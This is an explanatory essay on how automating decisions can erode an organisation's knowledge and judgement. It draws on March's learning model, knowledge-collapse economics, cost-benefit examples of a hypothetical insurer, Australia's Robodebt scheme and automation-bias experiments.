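Balasubramanian and his co-authors argue that losing variety and knowledge may worsen the "myopia of learning", an organisation's tendency to favour what is near and familiar. Balasubramanian illustrates this in *AI and Machine Learning* with a firm that has 100 applicants for a job. A model trained on past decisions can choose the best five in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit its statistical pattern. The firm will probably never discover the mistake, because it learns how applicants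 perform only if it hires them. The insurer has the same problem with claims it refuses.

The argument is theoretical and treats the benefits of variety more carefully than the costs. When handlers use different methods, two customers with identical kitchens may get different answers, which is unfair to one of them. The theory also predates today's generative AI, which Balasubramanian says he and his co-authors did not consider. The models they considered return only the most likely outcome, but a firm could ask a generative system for several readings of a file.

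### Why slow learners can leave a group knowing more

Variety helps an organisation only if it learns from the people who turn out to be right. March (1991) studied this with a computer simulation in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*. Exploration means trying new possibilities, and exploitation means making better use of what one already knows. The simulated organisation has members and a code, which stands for its shared rules and norms. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) explains how the simulation works.

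1. Reality is a list of facts, each with one of two values, such as true or false.
2. Every member has a belief about each fact, or no opinion. So does the code.
3. In each round, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability. This is the member's learning rate.
4. In the same round, the simulation finds the members whose beliefs are closer to reality than the code's. With a second fixed probability, it changes each item in the code to the view that most of them hold.

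March found that members of an organisation ended up with more accurate beliefs when they were slow to adopt its code of shared beliefs.

Jo shows why with a version simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose a water main has burst, the insurer's manual treats clusters of claims as fraud, and only the woman who answers complaint calls believes otherwise. Each week, the firm learns from her and corrects the manual with probability q, and she accepts the manual's view with probability p. If she accepts it before the firm learns from her, nobody holds the right belief any more, so the error becomes permanent. If neither happens, they are in the same position the following week.

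The firm therefore corrects its manual with probability q in any week, and loses the chance for good with probability p(1 − q). Its chance of ever getting the manual right is

q / (q + p(1 − q)) = q / (p + q − pq).

If q is 0.2 and she has a 90% chance of giving in each week, the firm eventually corrects the manual in 22% of cases. If she has a 10% chance, it does so in 71%. Quick learners spread the truth sooner once the manual is right, but while it is wrong they give up the beliefs the firm could have used to correct it.

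A mixture of learning speeds also helps. Suppose two people suspect a burst main. If each has a 50% chance each week of giving in, the firm has a 42% chance of correcting the manual, according to Jo's formula for two people. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same but the firm's chance rises to 72%. Nearly all of this comes from the more stubborn colleague, who alone would give the firm a 71% chance.

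*A computational study explaining processes underlying phase transition* (2018) also attributes the benefit of slow learners in March's model to beliefs staying diverse for longer. But it describes some populations that do better with a higher proportion of fast learners. These results also concern where a group ends up, and leave out what it loses while it waits.

If a system decides every claim, the manual's view takes effect at once, whatever the staff think. This resembles setting p to 1, which reduces the formula to q. The firm has one week to learn from the person who is right, and a 20% chance of doing so. The comparison is rough, because people can still privately believe in a burst main. But if nobody acts on that belief, the firm gets no results to learn from.

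Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, which studies AI systems that pool many people's beliefs. If such a system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Systems trained on local or specialised data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global system makes it worse on at least one subject. An insurer might therefore learn more from several regional claims models than from a national one.

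March's model is simpler than the insurer's situation in two ways. It can identify who is right by comparing people's beliefs with reality, whereas nobody at the insurer knows that the complaint handler is right. Its list of facts is also fixed. Members are uncertain about the answers but agree on the questions, so the model contains no ambiguity. If "burst main" isn't on the list, members can't learn it at any learning rate. The model gives a good reason to preserve disagreement for a while, but it can't show how someone comes to think of a second reading.

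### Adding machines to the model

*Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (Sturm, 2023) summarises simulations that Sturm and seven colleagues published in 2021, which added machine learners to March's model of an organisation. According to *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning* (Zhang, 2023), people in the extended model supply the machines with knowledge, the machines also learn independently, and what the machines learn goes into the organisation's code.

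The simulations give some support for automating. When machines learned well from the start, the organisation had less need for people to explore, so members could adopt the code quickly with less harm. Sturm concludes that such machines can counteract the myopia of learning, while Balasubramanian and his co-authors expect machine learning to make it worse.

How much people should adjust the machines depended on how well the machines learned initially and how readily people adopted the code.

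| | People adopt the code quickly | People adopt the code slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Machines learn poorly at first | Adjustments help, but each further one helps less | Adjustments help, and further ones help more |
| Machines learn well at first | Each further adjustment helps less | Adjustments help up to a point, and more than that does harm |

The harm in the last case may arise because people who are still exploring pass many untested beliefs on to machines that were doing well without them. Sturm still advises firms never to take people entirely out of the process. Reaching a high level of knowledge took at least moderate adjustment, and he thinks this work needs subject experts as well as the IT department. When reality kept changing, the organisation also needed people to explore and a quick way to put the best-informed members' beliefs into the code. Good machines helped most in the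 most changeable settings.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Sturm's learn about reality independently, while the insurer's model learns only from how the insurer handled past claims. The insurer could make its system more like Sturm's by picking a few refused claims at random each week and sending someone to look at each kitchen.

### A trading desk where both kept learning

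Sturm also studied a real case, the futures trading desk of an investment firm called AllGI. Its traders choose among more than 190 trading algorithms, which are ready-made rules for carrying out an order. In 2020 the firm added a machine-learning system that chose an algorithm and traded by itself. The traders had limited the system to 22 of the algorithms and described the market to it with four variables, including how widely prices varied and how often other people traded.

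From 19 February 2021, the system also showed the traders what it would do with each of their orders. Over the next eight weeks, the desk's trading results were better than in the previous 11, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The traders followed the advice more often in easy, familiar markets. In difficult markets, they used it mainly to see what the firm had already tried and what nobody had explored. They also used a wider range of algorithms than the system did, and when the firm retrained the system on their trades, its advice changed.

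So the machine exploited while the people explored, and each improved what the other had to work with. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, so a change in the markets could explain some of the gain. One of the researchers also worked for the firm as a trader. The bigger obstacle to applying this at the insurer is that a claims handler may never learn whether a refusal was right. Every trade, by contrast, gets a score against a benchmark price soon after it happens, and traders' bonuses depend on these scores.

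Sturm warns that the benefit of the machine's advice could fade in the longer term. The advice was useful because people and the machine approached trading differently, but they were learning from each other and would probably become more alike. Eight weeks is too short to see whether that would reduce the benefit.

### When learning mostly benefits other people

Learning takes effort, which March's model leaves out, and people make less effort when someone gives them the answer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how much effort people choose to put into learning. The model covers whole communities, but the same reasoning is relevant to firms.

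In the model, a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge helps everyone who faces a type of problem, as an understanding of diseases helps every doctor. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. In the basic model, context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

The same effort produces both knowledge about a particular case and general knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that would help strangers if she wrote it up. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. The AI in the model gives excellent advice about a person's particular case but adds nothing to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes unless people renew it.

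Let X measure how precisely the community understands the general situation. Let E be the total effort its members put into learning, λ the amount each unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and D the amount by which the world changes in one period. Then

1/X(next period) = 1/(X + λE) + D.

Suppose X is 4, λE is 1 and D is 0.05. Then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X stays at 4, and learning just keeps up with change. If good AI advice leads people to halve their effort, X falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually settles near 2.9. It may fall further, because people who understand less about the general situation get less out of studying their own case, and so put in still less effort.

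Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to a fall in the rewards of learning. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 4%. When general knowledge (X) is very low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, effort therefore falls faster than the amount needed as X shrinks, and a community that starts with too little knowledge ends up with none. Once the AI is accurate enough, this happens however much the community knew at the start.

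If the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap, but better AI still lowers the stock of general knowledge. In both cases, people may gain from moderately accurate advice but lose from very accurate advice. Where traps exist, the best level of accuracy can be close to the level that causes collapse. For communities that share knowledge very widely, Acemoglu and colleagues calculate a margin of less than 20% between the two.

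*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, derives a drastic policy from it, in which governments would suspend AI agents until public knowledge had recovered, then permanently limit how accurate the agents' advice could be. The summary also suggests improving the ways people pool knowledge, which always helps in the model and requires no one to accept worse advice.

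The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that the person supplies the general knowledge. An AI that combined both kinds of knowledge and gave the right treatment would be useful even to a doctor who had forgotten her anatomy, just as the accountants' program was useful to them until managers withdrew it. The basic model also leaves out discoveries made by AI. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it still declines unless this source is strong. This exception matters more as AI does more research.

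In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that every generation in the model consists of identical people who live for one period and never overlap. Real communities include older members who pass on their knowledge, and Robbins argues that adding them would change the main results about stability. The objection applies to the insurer, whose experienced team leader could spend her afternoons teaching. But her teaching would slow the loss only as long as the firm employs both her and someone for her to teach.

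Some evidence fits the model's first step. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and people read and write less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Stone Center calls such evidence suggestive, which seems right, because fewer questions could mean that people have stopped sharing new knowledge or just that they have stopped repeating old questions.

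Unlike a community of strangers, an insurer can pay a handler for time spent learning things that help her colleagues, because the insurer benefits too. Managers who see the problem in the model can therefore solve it within their own firm. The problem returns when the handler leaves and another insurer benefits from what she learned.

### Who trains the next specialists?

When a system takes over the leaking dishwasher cases, the firm notices that it saves the handlers' wages, but it may not notice that it also loses the training those cases provided. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by Ide (2025) in which automating entry-level tasks stops novices from working beside experts, and the resulting loss of unwritten knowledge can reduce growth in the long run.

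Newcomers also bring ideas that nobody else at the firm has. In March's model, a new member arrives with random beliefs, some of which are right where the code is wrong. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends the model, finds that a low level of staff turnover helps an organisation learn and partly makes up for members who adopt the code too fast. A trainee who asks why a cluster of claims has to mean fraud may help the insurer, even if she asks only because she doesn't know the rule.

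Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how firms could unintentionally cut this supply of people. An AI produces work that looks good, and managers infer that it has replaced the ability behind the work. They hire fewer people and depend more on outside suppliers. Problems then build up unnoticed, as experienced staff spend more time checking output, unwritten knowledge disappears and fewer beginners get a start. Rohde calls the managers' mistake "capability masking" and the slower loss that follows "capability erosion".

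His evidence that firms have begun to do this comes mostly from their own announcements. Microsoft cut about 3% of its workforce in May 2025 and emphasised that it was reorganising for a changing market. The following month, Amazon's chief executive predicted that AI would leave the company with fewer corporate employees in the years ahead. Salesforce said that because of AI it didn't need to recruit as many engineers and customer service staff.

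Rohde accepts that these examples don't prove that AI is replacing workers one for one. They also don't separate trainees from experienced staff, so they can't show that firms are training fewer beginners. Hiring can also fall for reasons other than AI. American employers shed 92,000 jobs in February 2026, and a weak labour market is hard on beginners. Better evidence would compare how many juniors firms hired before and after automating entry-level work, and how many of those juniors were doing senior work five years later. AI adoption is too recent for full five-year data.

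AI can also help beginners on the job. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and others (2025), who found that customer service agents at one firm worked better when an AI gave them relevant background on each problem. Trainees at the insurer might learn from a system like that, especially if they made up their own minds first, as the trials of AI coaching suggest. A firm that stops hiring trainees gets neither effect.

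### What is preparing for a rare crisis worth?

A firm may understand all this and still decide that the loss is acceptable. Suppose the insurer spends £400,000 a year on a small team that investigates strange claims by hand and trains newcomers. In a rare crisis, such as a burst main under a whole district, wrongful refusals would cost the firm £12 million without the team and £2 million with it. If p is the chance of a crisis in any year, the team is worth p × £10 million a year on average, and it pays for itself when

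p × £10 million > £400,000, or p > 4%.

At 5%, the team saves an average of £500,000 a year and is worth keeping. At 3%, it saves an average of £300,000, which is £100,000 less than it costs. If these figures are right, an insurer could understand the situation fully and still close the team at 3%.

Managers will find it hard to tell a 3% yearly chance of a crisis from a 5% one. A firm has about a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a crisis at 3%, and about 60% at 5%, so a quiet decade is weak evidence of which side of the line the firm is on. A manager can also gain from the wrong choice. At 5%, one who closes the team and moves to another job after three years has an 86% chance of leaving before any crisis, with £1.2 million of savings to her credit. March similarly argued that organisational learning which favours exploitation is likely to work in the short run but be self-destructive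 in the long run.

If managers can't see that staff knowledge has decayed, they also misjudge what the team is worth. They may think that ordinary staff, who used to know a good deal about flooded kitchens, could keep the cost of a crisis to £4 million. With a 5% chance of a crisis each year, the team then seems to save only £100,000 a year, so they close it.

A firm that cannot see its team's skills decaying may also keep a team that is no longer worth its cost. If the team has lost so much practice to the system that it could only hold the loss to £7 million, it is worth £250,000 a year at 5%, but the firm is paying £400,000 for it. Spending another £50,000 a year on practice with unfamiliar claims would be worthwhile if it kept the team at full strength, since the firm would then pay £450,000 for protection worth £500,000.

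Asking staff how good they are won't settle the matter. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Rohde cites, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still a warning that people can misjudge their own performance.

**If rebuilding takes years**, closing the team at 3% becomes riskier, because the chance of a crisis may rise. Suppose the water company's pipes are ageing, and that chance could jump from 3% to 10% a year. If the insurer could rebuild the team overnight, it could close it now, save £100,000 a year and reopen it after the jump. If rebuilding takes three years, the insurer will spend those years paying for trainees who can't yet help. Going without protection then worth £1 million a year would cost it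 £3 million, or thirty years of savings. Ignoring interest, the insurer should therefore keep the team at 3% if it thinks the chance of such a jump is more than about one in thirty each year. This also assumes that someone notices the jump when it happens.

How long rebuilding takes depends on the skill. Players in the investment game run by Bauer and colleagues had nearly caught up after six games, while the accountants needed about two years. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations often expect human ability to return once they withdraw a system, but the people and their unwritten knowledge may be gone. There is little evidence on this, even for one of his examples. Amazon dropped an experimental recruiting tool that had learned to mark down women, but there is no independent account of whether three years with the tool affected Amazon's recruiters' judgement.

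**If trained staff leave for rivals**, the insurer pays for protection that other firms get. Suppose a quarter of the ability it paid for has moved to other insurers by the time a crisis comes. At 5%, the team is then worth £375,000 to the insurer, which is less than it costs. The other £125,000 goes to the new employers, because the people who left will limit the damage when those firms have a crisis. The insurers as a group gain £500,000 from £400,000 of training, yet each would do better to stop training and hire from the others, which would leave no trained staff to hire if they all did it.

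Balasubramanian describes a similar risk with machine-learning skills. While a technology is new, few workers have experience with it, and losing them can cost a firm a lot. Paying people more to stay would help the insurer, and an industry could share the cost of a training scheme. Professions such as medicine go further by requiring everyone to train for years. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, this requirement keeps learning from falling sharply as AI improves.

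The calculation leaves out other people's losses. Suppose a skilled team would also save customers £4 million in repair bills in a crisis. At 3%, the team is then worth £420,000 a year to the insurer and its customers combined, and closing it leaves them worse off as a group. Closing it still saves the insurer money, unless a court or regulator makes the insurer pay for the harm.

### When to let a skill go

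A firm still need not preserve every skill. Nobody at the insurer needs to calculate premiums by hand, since arithmetic has an agreed answer and other people can check it. If the software failed, the insurer could find someone within the hour to do the calculations. The accounting firm also had good reason to try automating repetitive steps again once its staff understood what those steps were for.

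A firm is usually right to let a skill go when mistakes show up quickly and do little damage, and when it could relearn the skill or hire someone who has it before much harm was done. Losing a skill is riskier when people notice other things while using it. Typing plumbers' names into a spreadsheet is dull, but someone doing it might notice the same name twice. Before automating a task like that, the insurer should ask its staff what they have found out by accident while doing it.

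A firm can usually choose something between a full team and nothing. Suppose the insurer could pay a firm of loss adjusters £100,000 a year to be on call, and they would limit the cost of a crisis to £6 million. At a 3% yearly risk, this saves £180,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying, though the full team is not. The on-call adjusters are still the better choice at 5%, and the full team becomes better only above 7.5%. But the adjusters will be good at assessing flooded kitchens only if other insurers still send them to inspect some, and those insurers may be buying claims systems too.

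## What did Australia's Robodebt scheme show about reading evidence against one's own system?

Employing people who can interpret unusual cases helps only if somebody acts on what they say. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Government lawyers saw the flaw before the scheme began. Staff, welfare groups and tribunal members pointed it out while the scheme was running, but the government continued until it faced defeat in court.

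The Department of Human Services ran Robodebt through Centrelink, which pays benefits, while the Department of Social Services handled policy and legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview, which calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

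### A year's income in 26 equal parts

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight, so that help arrives when they need it. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. To compare the two, Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights.

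Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the financial year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She earned $2,000 in each of her 13 working fortnights and nothing in the other 13, and she reported this correctly. Her employer gives the tax office the total without saying which months she worked, as the rules allow. The calculation is then

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000.

She now appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight, so all 13 of her honest claims look false. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to only $50. She therefore seems to have been overpaid $450 each time, or $5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the demand to $6,435, even though she owes nothing.

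The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same wage all year. It would also have worked for this woman if her employer had supplied exact dates. It goes wrong for people with casual or seasonal jobs, which many people on benefits have.

### Who had to prove what

For years before Robodebt, Human Services compared its files with tax data and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their earnings.

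Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making* that Centrelink sent letters without any human check, although it was still legally responsible for establishing that a debt existed. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had advised them to keep payslips for six months and some of their employers had since closed. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

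This made it possible to handle far more cases. The volume rose from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, according to Daly's *Artificial Administration in Action*.

It also meant that nobody looked into why a person had not replied. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The others might have accepted the figures, moved house, misunderstood the letter, or assumed that they had finished with Centrelink years ago. The scheme treated all of them as people with no evidence to offer. People who did reply could also be charged a debt. The website showed them what an employer had paid them over the year, and many confirmed the figure because it was correct. The system then averaged it and charged them a debt, without having warned them that it would. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online process.

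### Five years of warnings

The table lists the main warnings and what officials did with them. Most are taken from the Royal Commission's overview. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* adds the letter from the tax office and the warning from Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer.

| When | Who | The warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
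| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services | Averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor | Staff had to raise debts despite evidence that none existed | The scheme expanded |
| December 2016 | The tax office, welfare groups and the press | The department was misusing tax data and demanding money people did not owe | Ministers defended the scheme |
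| From 2017 | Tribunal members | Averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The law does not permit averaging of this kind | Its advice stayed in draft, and nobody acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers | Averaging could not establish a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Human Services recalculated that debt as zero and sought more advice |
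| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers | Averaged income cannot prove a debt without further evidence | In November, the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

Taylor wrote to her supervisor that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". She retired in mid-2017, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded. Riotact (2023) also quotes a former Centrelink employee who told the inquiry that colleagues at one service centre had considered averaging illegal and unfair "from day one".

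The tribunal rulings should have been harder to ignore, because Human Services had a duty to take them into account. If it disagreed with a ruling, it was supposed to refer the case to Social Services, which could appeal and get a definite answer. Instead, it usually did what the tribunal ordered for that person and changed nothing for anyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people could not learn from them that others had won with the same argument. Air France and its suppliers had made a similar mistake when they treated nine reports of lost speed readings as a problem with ice. Both organisations dealt with cases individually and missed what they had in common, although Human Services also had a reason to prefer this approach.

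The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry in January 2017. Social Services sent him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court ruling. He pressed for earlier advice and received the 2014 opinion, along with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. Human Services staff contributed a good deal to the Ombudsman's report, which concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then quoted the report to critics as proof that Robodebt was legal.

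The departments supplied the evidence, and when it appeared under the Ombudsman's name, they treated it as independent confirmation. Weick's term "enactment" describes this quite well.

### What the scheme cost

The government had expected a budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. It ended up refunding $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelling debts of $1.751 billion. In November 2020 it settled a class action for a further $112 million on the day the trial was due to start.

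The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million in June 2026. About 125,000 people will share $475 million of it. SBS News also reports that the total cost to the government is more than $2.4 billion, and that some of the scheme's victims went without food and some died by suicide.

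The case isn't quite over. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that financed the lawsuit appealed in August. In September, Parliament passed a law exempting the compensation from tax and income tests, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, a payout might have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefit.

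### Unable or unwilling?

The departments may have lost the means to interpret these warnings, or they may have understood them well enough and had reasons to set them aside. The outcome looks the same in either case, but the officials' behaviour would differ. Officials who were confused about the law would have every reason to want a clear ruling, while those who expected the ruling to go against them would have a reason to avoid one.

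Human Services often avoided testing whether income averaging was lawful. In a Federal Court case in March 2019, it recalculated a woman's debt as zero, hoping she would drop the case, instead of defending the method in court. The unfinished advice from Clayton Utz fits the same pattern, as does the proposal to Cabinet, which stated that Robodebt would not change how officials assessed income.

The strongest evidence of unwillingness comes from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found, on the balance of probabilities, that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 by saying that the scheme would not use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Withnell disputed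 the case against him, and the investigators did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution. They cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was Minister for Social Services in 2015 and later prime minister.

The same investigation also supports the other explanation. It blamed Withnell's conduct partly on his colleagues' "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation", their failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, and a rushed timetable. Ministers received the scheme as one of 51 budget proposals from a single portfolio, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison understood the proposal relied on averaging and had received a warning about the law, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that he relied on his officials, who had told him that no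 new law was necessary.

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement in 2021, thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. That was a reasonable view of the evidence he had, two years before the Royal Commission published what it had found in the departments' files.

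Neither explanation fits everyone involved, because different people knew different things. Taylor understood the problem but had no power to change the scheme. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Withnell's assurances led Wilson to believe in 2015 that Human Services had dropped averaging. Wilson later found out that it had not, and in 2017 she misled the Ombudsman, whose job was to check, by withholding this. If that is right, Withnell's unwillingness left Wilson unable to see the problem at first. The Royal Commission was more sceptical, thinking that nobody closely involved in 2015 could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed, since the expected savings had hardly moved.

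People can also be in a state between the two, where they suspect the answer and take care not to find out. The Royal Commission thought it remarkable how little interest anyone had shown in whether Robodebt was legal. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants ‘lost their way’ and broke rules* (2024) describes a later public service inquiry, which found that intimidating leaders had made staff afraid to raise risks, and that colleagues often took criticism as an attempt to delay government policy. Withnell told investigators that he was exhausted by 2015. They concluded that his superior's demands had probably worn him down until he preferred a quieter life to insisting on integrity. By 2017, ministers had also defended the scheme in public, which made it more embarrassing to admit that the critics were right.

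The evidence favours unwillingness among a few senior officials, and ignorance, fear and misplaced trust among many others. It gives little support to the idea that automation had eroded the departments' skills. Lawyers at Social Services identified the problem in 2014, before there was a system to rely on. When a tribunal overturned a debt, Human Services could still obtain other evidence and work out what the person had really earned. Rinta-Kahila et al. report that Centrelink staff could not always explain how the system had calculated a debt. But the letters did not explain the calculation either, so the staff may only have lacked information, and nobody measured their skills before and after the system was introduced.

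### How much was due to automation?

People chose the averaging rule and applied it themselves before the online system was released, so false debts were possible even when staff handled the cases. Services Australia, formerly Human Services, lists a "Manual Intervention Process" as the first version of the scheme. In 2015, staff using that version relied on the employers' figures to raise a debt whenever someone failed to respond. Taylor sent her warning several months before the online system's first limited release in July 2016.

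Automation changed how many there were. Let N be the number of cases in a year, e the share in which averaging produces a false debt, and c the share of false debts that somebody catches in time. The number of people wrongly charged is then

N × e × (1 − c).

Suppose averaging produces a false debt in half of all cases and officers catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. With 20,000 cases a year, 1,000 people a year are left with a false debt. With 20,000 cases a week and equally careful checking, 52,000 are. If the department also removes the officers, and only four in ten recipients manage to clear themselves, the number rises to 312,000. In this example, the extra volume multiplies the number of false debts by 52, and removing the officers multiplies it by another six.

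Because the effects of the rule and the automation multiply, nobody can say what percentage of the harm each caused. With a sound rule, there would have been no false debts for automation to multiply. Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Royal Commission called automation, and the accompanying removal of people, a key factor. That seems a fair description, provided it does not obscure the responsibility of the officials who chose the rule.

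Automation probably also affected which warnings the department received. Taylor's job was to open the file, so she noticed that there was no debt. Once letters went out without anyone reading the files, more of the evidence had to come from the people who received the letters. They took longer to be heard, and ministers could dismiss them as people who didn't want to repay what they owed. The program could not respond to any of this. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission found that the program's rules would stay in place until somebody changed them.

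It also gave officials a reason to ignore the warnings. The expected savings depended on handling hundreds of thousands of cases with almost no staff time. Withnell agreed under questioning that costs would have risen if the department had given up automatic averaging. Officials who took the warnings seriously would have had to bring back the compliance officers and explain the lost savings to ministers.

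The Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address both explanations. To deal with ignorance, the Commission proposed that senior executives spend time serving the public, that managers respond to feedback from front-line staff, and that the agency consider setting up a training college. To make it harder to bury bad news, it proposed that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, that they finalise any draft advice within three months or record why not, and that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. A month at a Centrelink counter might have taught an executive what Taylor knew, but the executive would still have been under pressure to deliver the promised $1.7 billion in savings.

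## Why does human approval often fail to keep judgement in use?

An obvious remedy for a scheme like Robodebt is to have a person approve each decision again. Suppose the home insurer does this. Its system still prepares every refusal, but a claims handler must approve each one before the letter goes out. She opens the bus driver's file and sees a summary of his form, the score of 0.83 and a proposed refusal. Approving the refusal takes one click, but to override it she has to choose a reason from a list and write a paragraph for her manager. She has about a minute for each file.

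Handlers in the old office started with a flooded kitchen and tried to find out what had happened, whereas this handler starts with an answer already on the screen. The screen presents the claim as a question of fraud, and its list of reasons doesn't include a burst water main. Accepting the answer is the default, so, as Jemielniak warned, only disagreement takes time and has to be justified.

A score can also change what people think about. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to weigh the risk against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, warn that a risk score may draw officials' attention to risk at the expense of other values, so better predictions need not produce better decisions. Likewise, the handler may judge the chance of fraud correctly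 without considering what her firm owes the people in the street.

Even a little extra effort can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The insurer could therefore reduce overrides just by making the form longer.

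### Eighty students and a fallible assistant

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits long before offices used fraud scores. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing the same task with and without an automated assistant. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons at 100 events, when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half the students had an assistant that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the assistant could be wrong but the gauges were always correct. The assistant stayed silent during six events and gave a false instruction at six others.

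The students made two kinds of error. An omission error means missing something because the machine didn't flag it. Students with the assistant missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A commission error means following a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. On average, students obeyed 3.92 of the six false instructions, and only one student obeyed none.

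The students didn't check the gauges, even though they underestimated the assistant's reliability, guessing about 82% when it was 94%. Too much trust therefore can't easily explain why they didn't check, and telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough to make them check.

Yet the students with the assistant did better overall, getting 88.67 of the 100 events right against 83.68 for those without it. Their advantage came from the 88 events where the assistant worked properly, of which they got about 83 right and the others about 72. On the 12 where it failed, they got about 5.6 right and the others about 11.8. They still had the ability to read a gauge after a session of little more than an hour, but had stopped using it.

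Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake in another study. According to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), virtually all of them shut down an engine in a simulator after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs to check. The pilots later wrote that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If claims handlers also remember checking details they never saw, a written note explaining an approval is weak evidence that anybody looked at the file.

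*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they would for a handler with thirty files to clear.

### Reviewers who overrule too much

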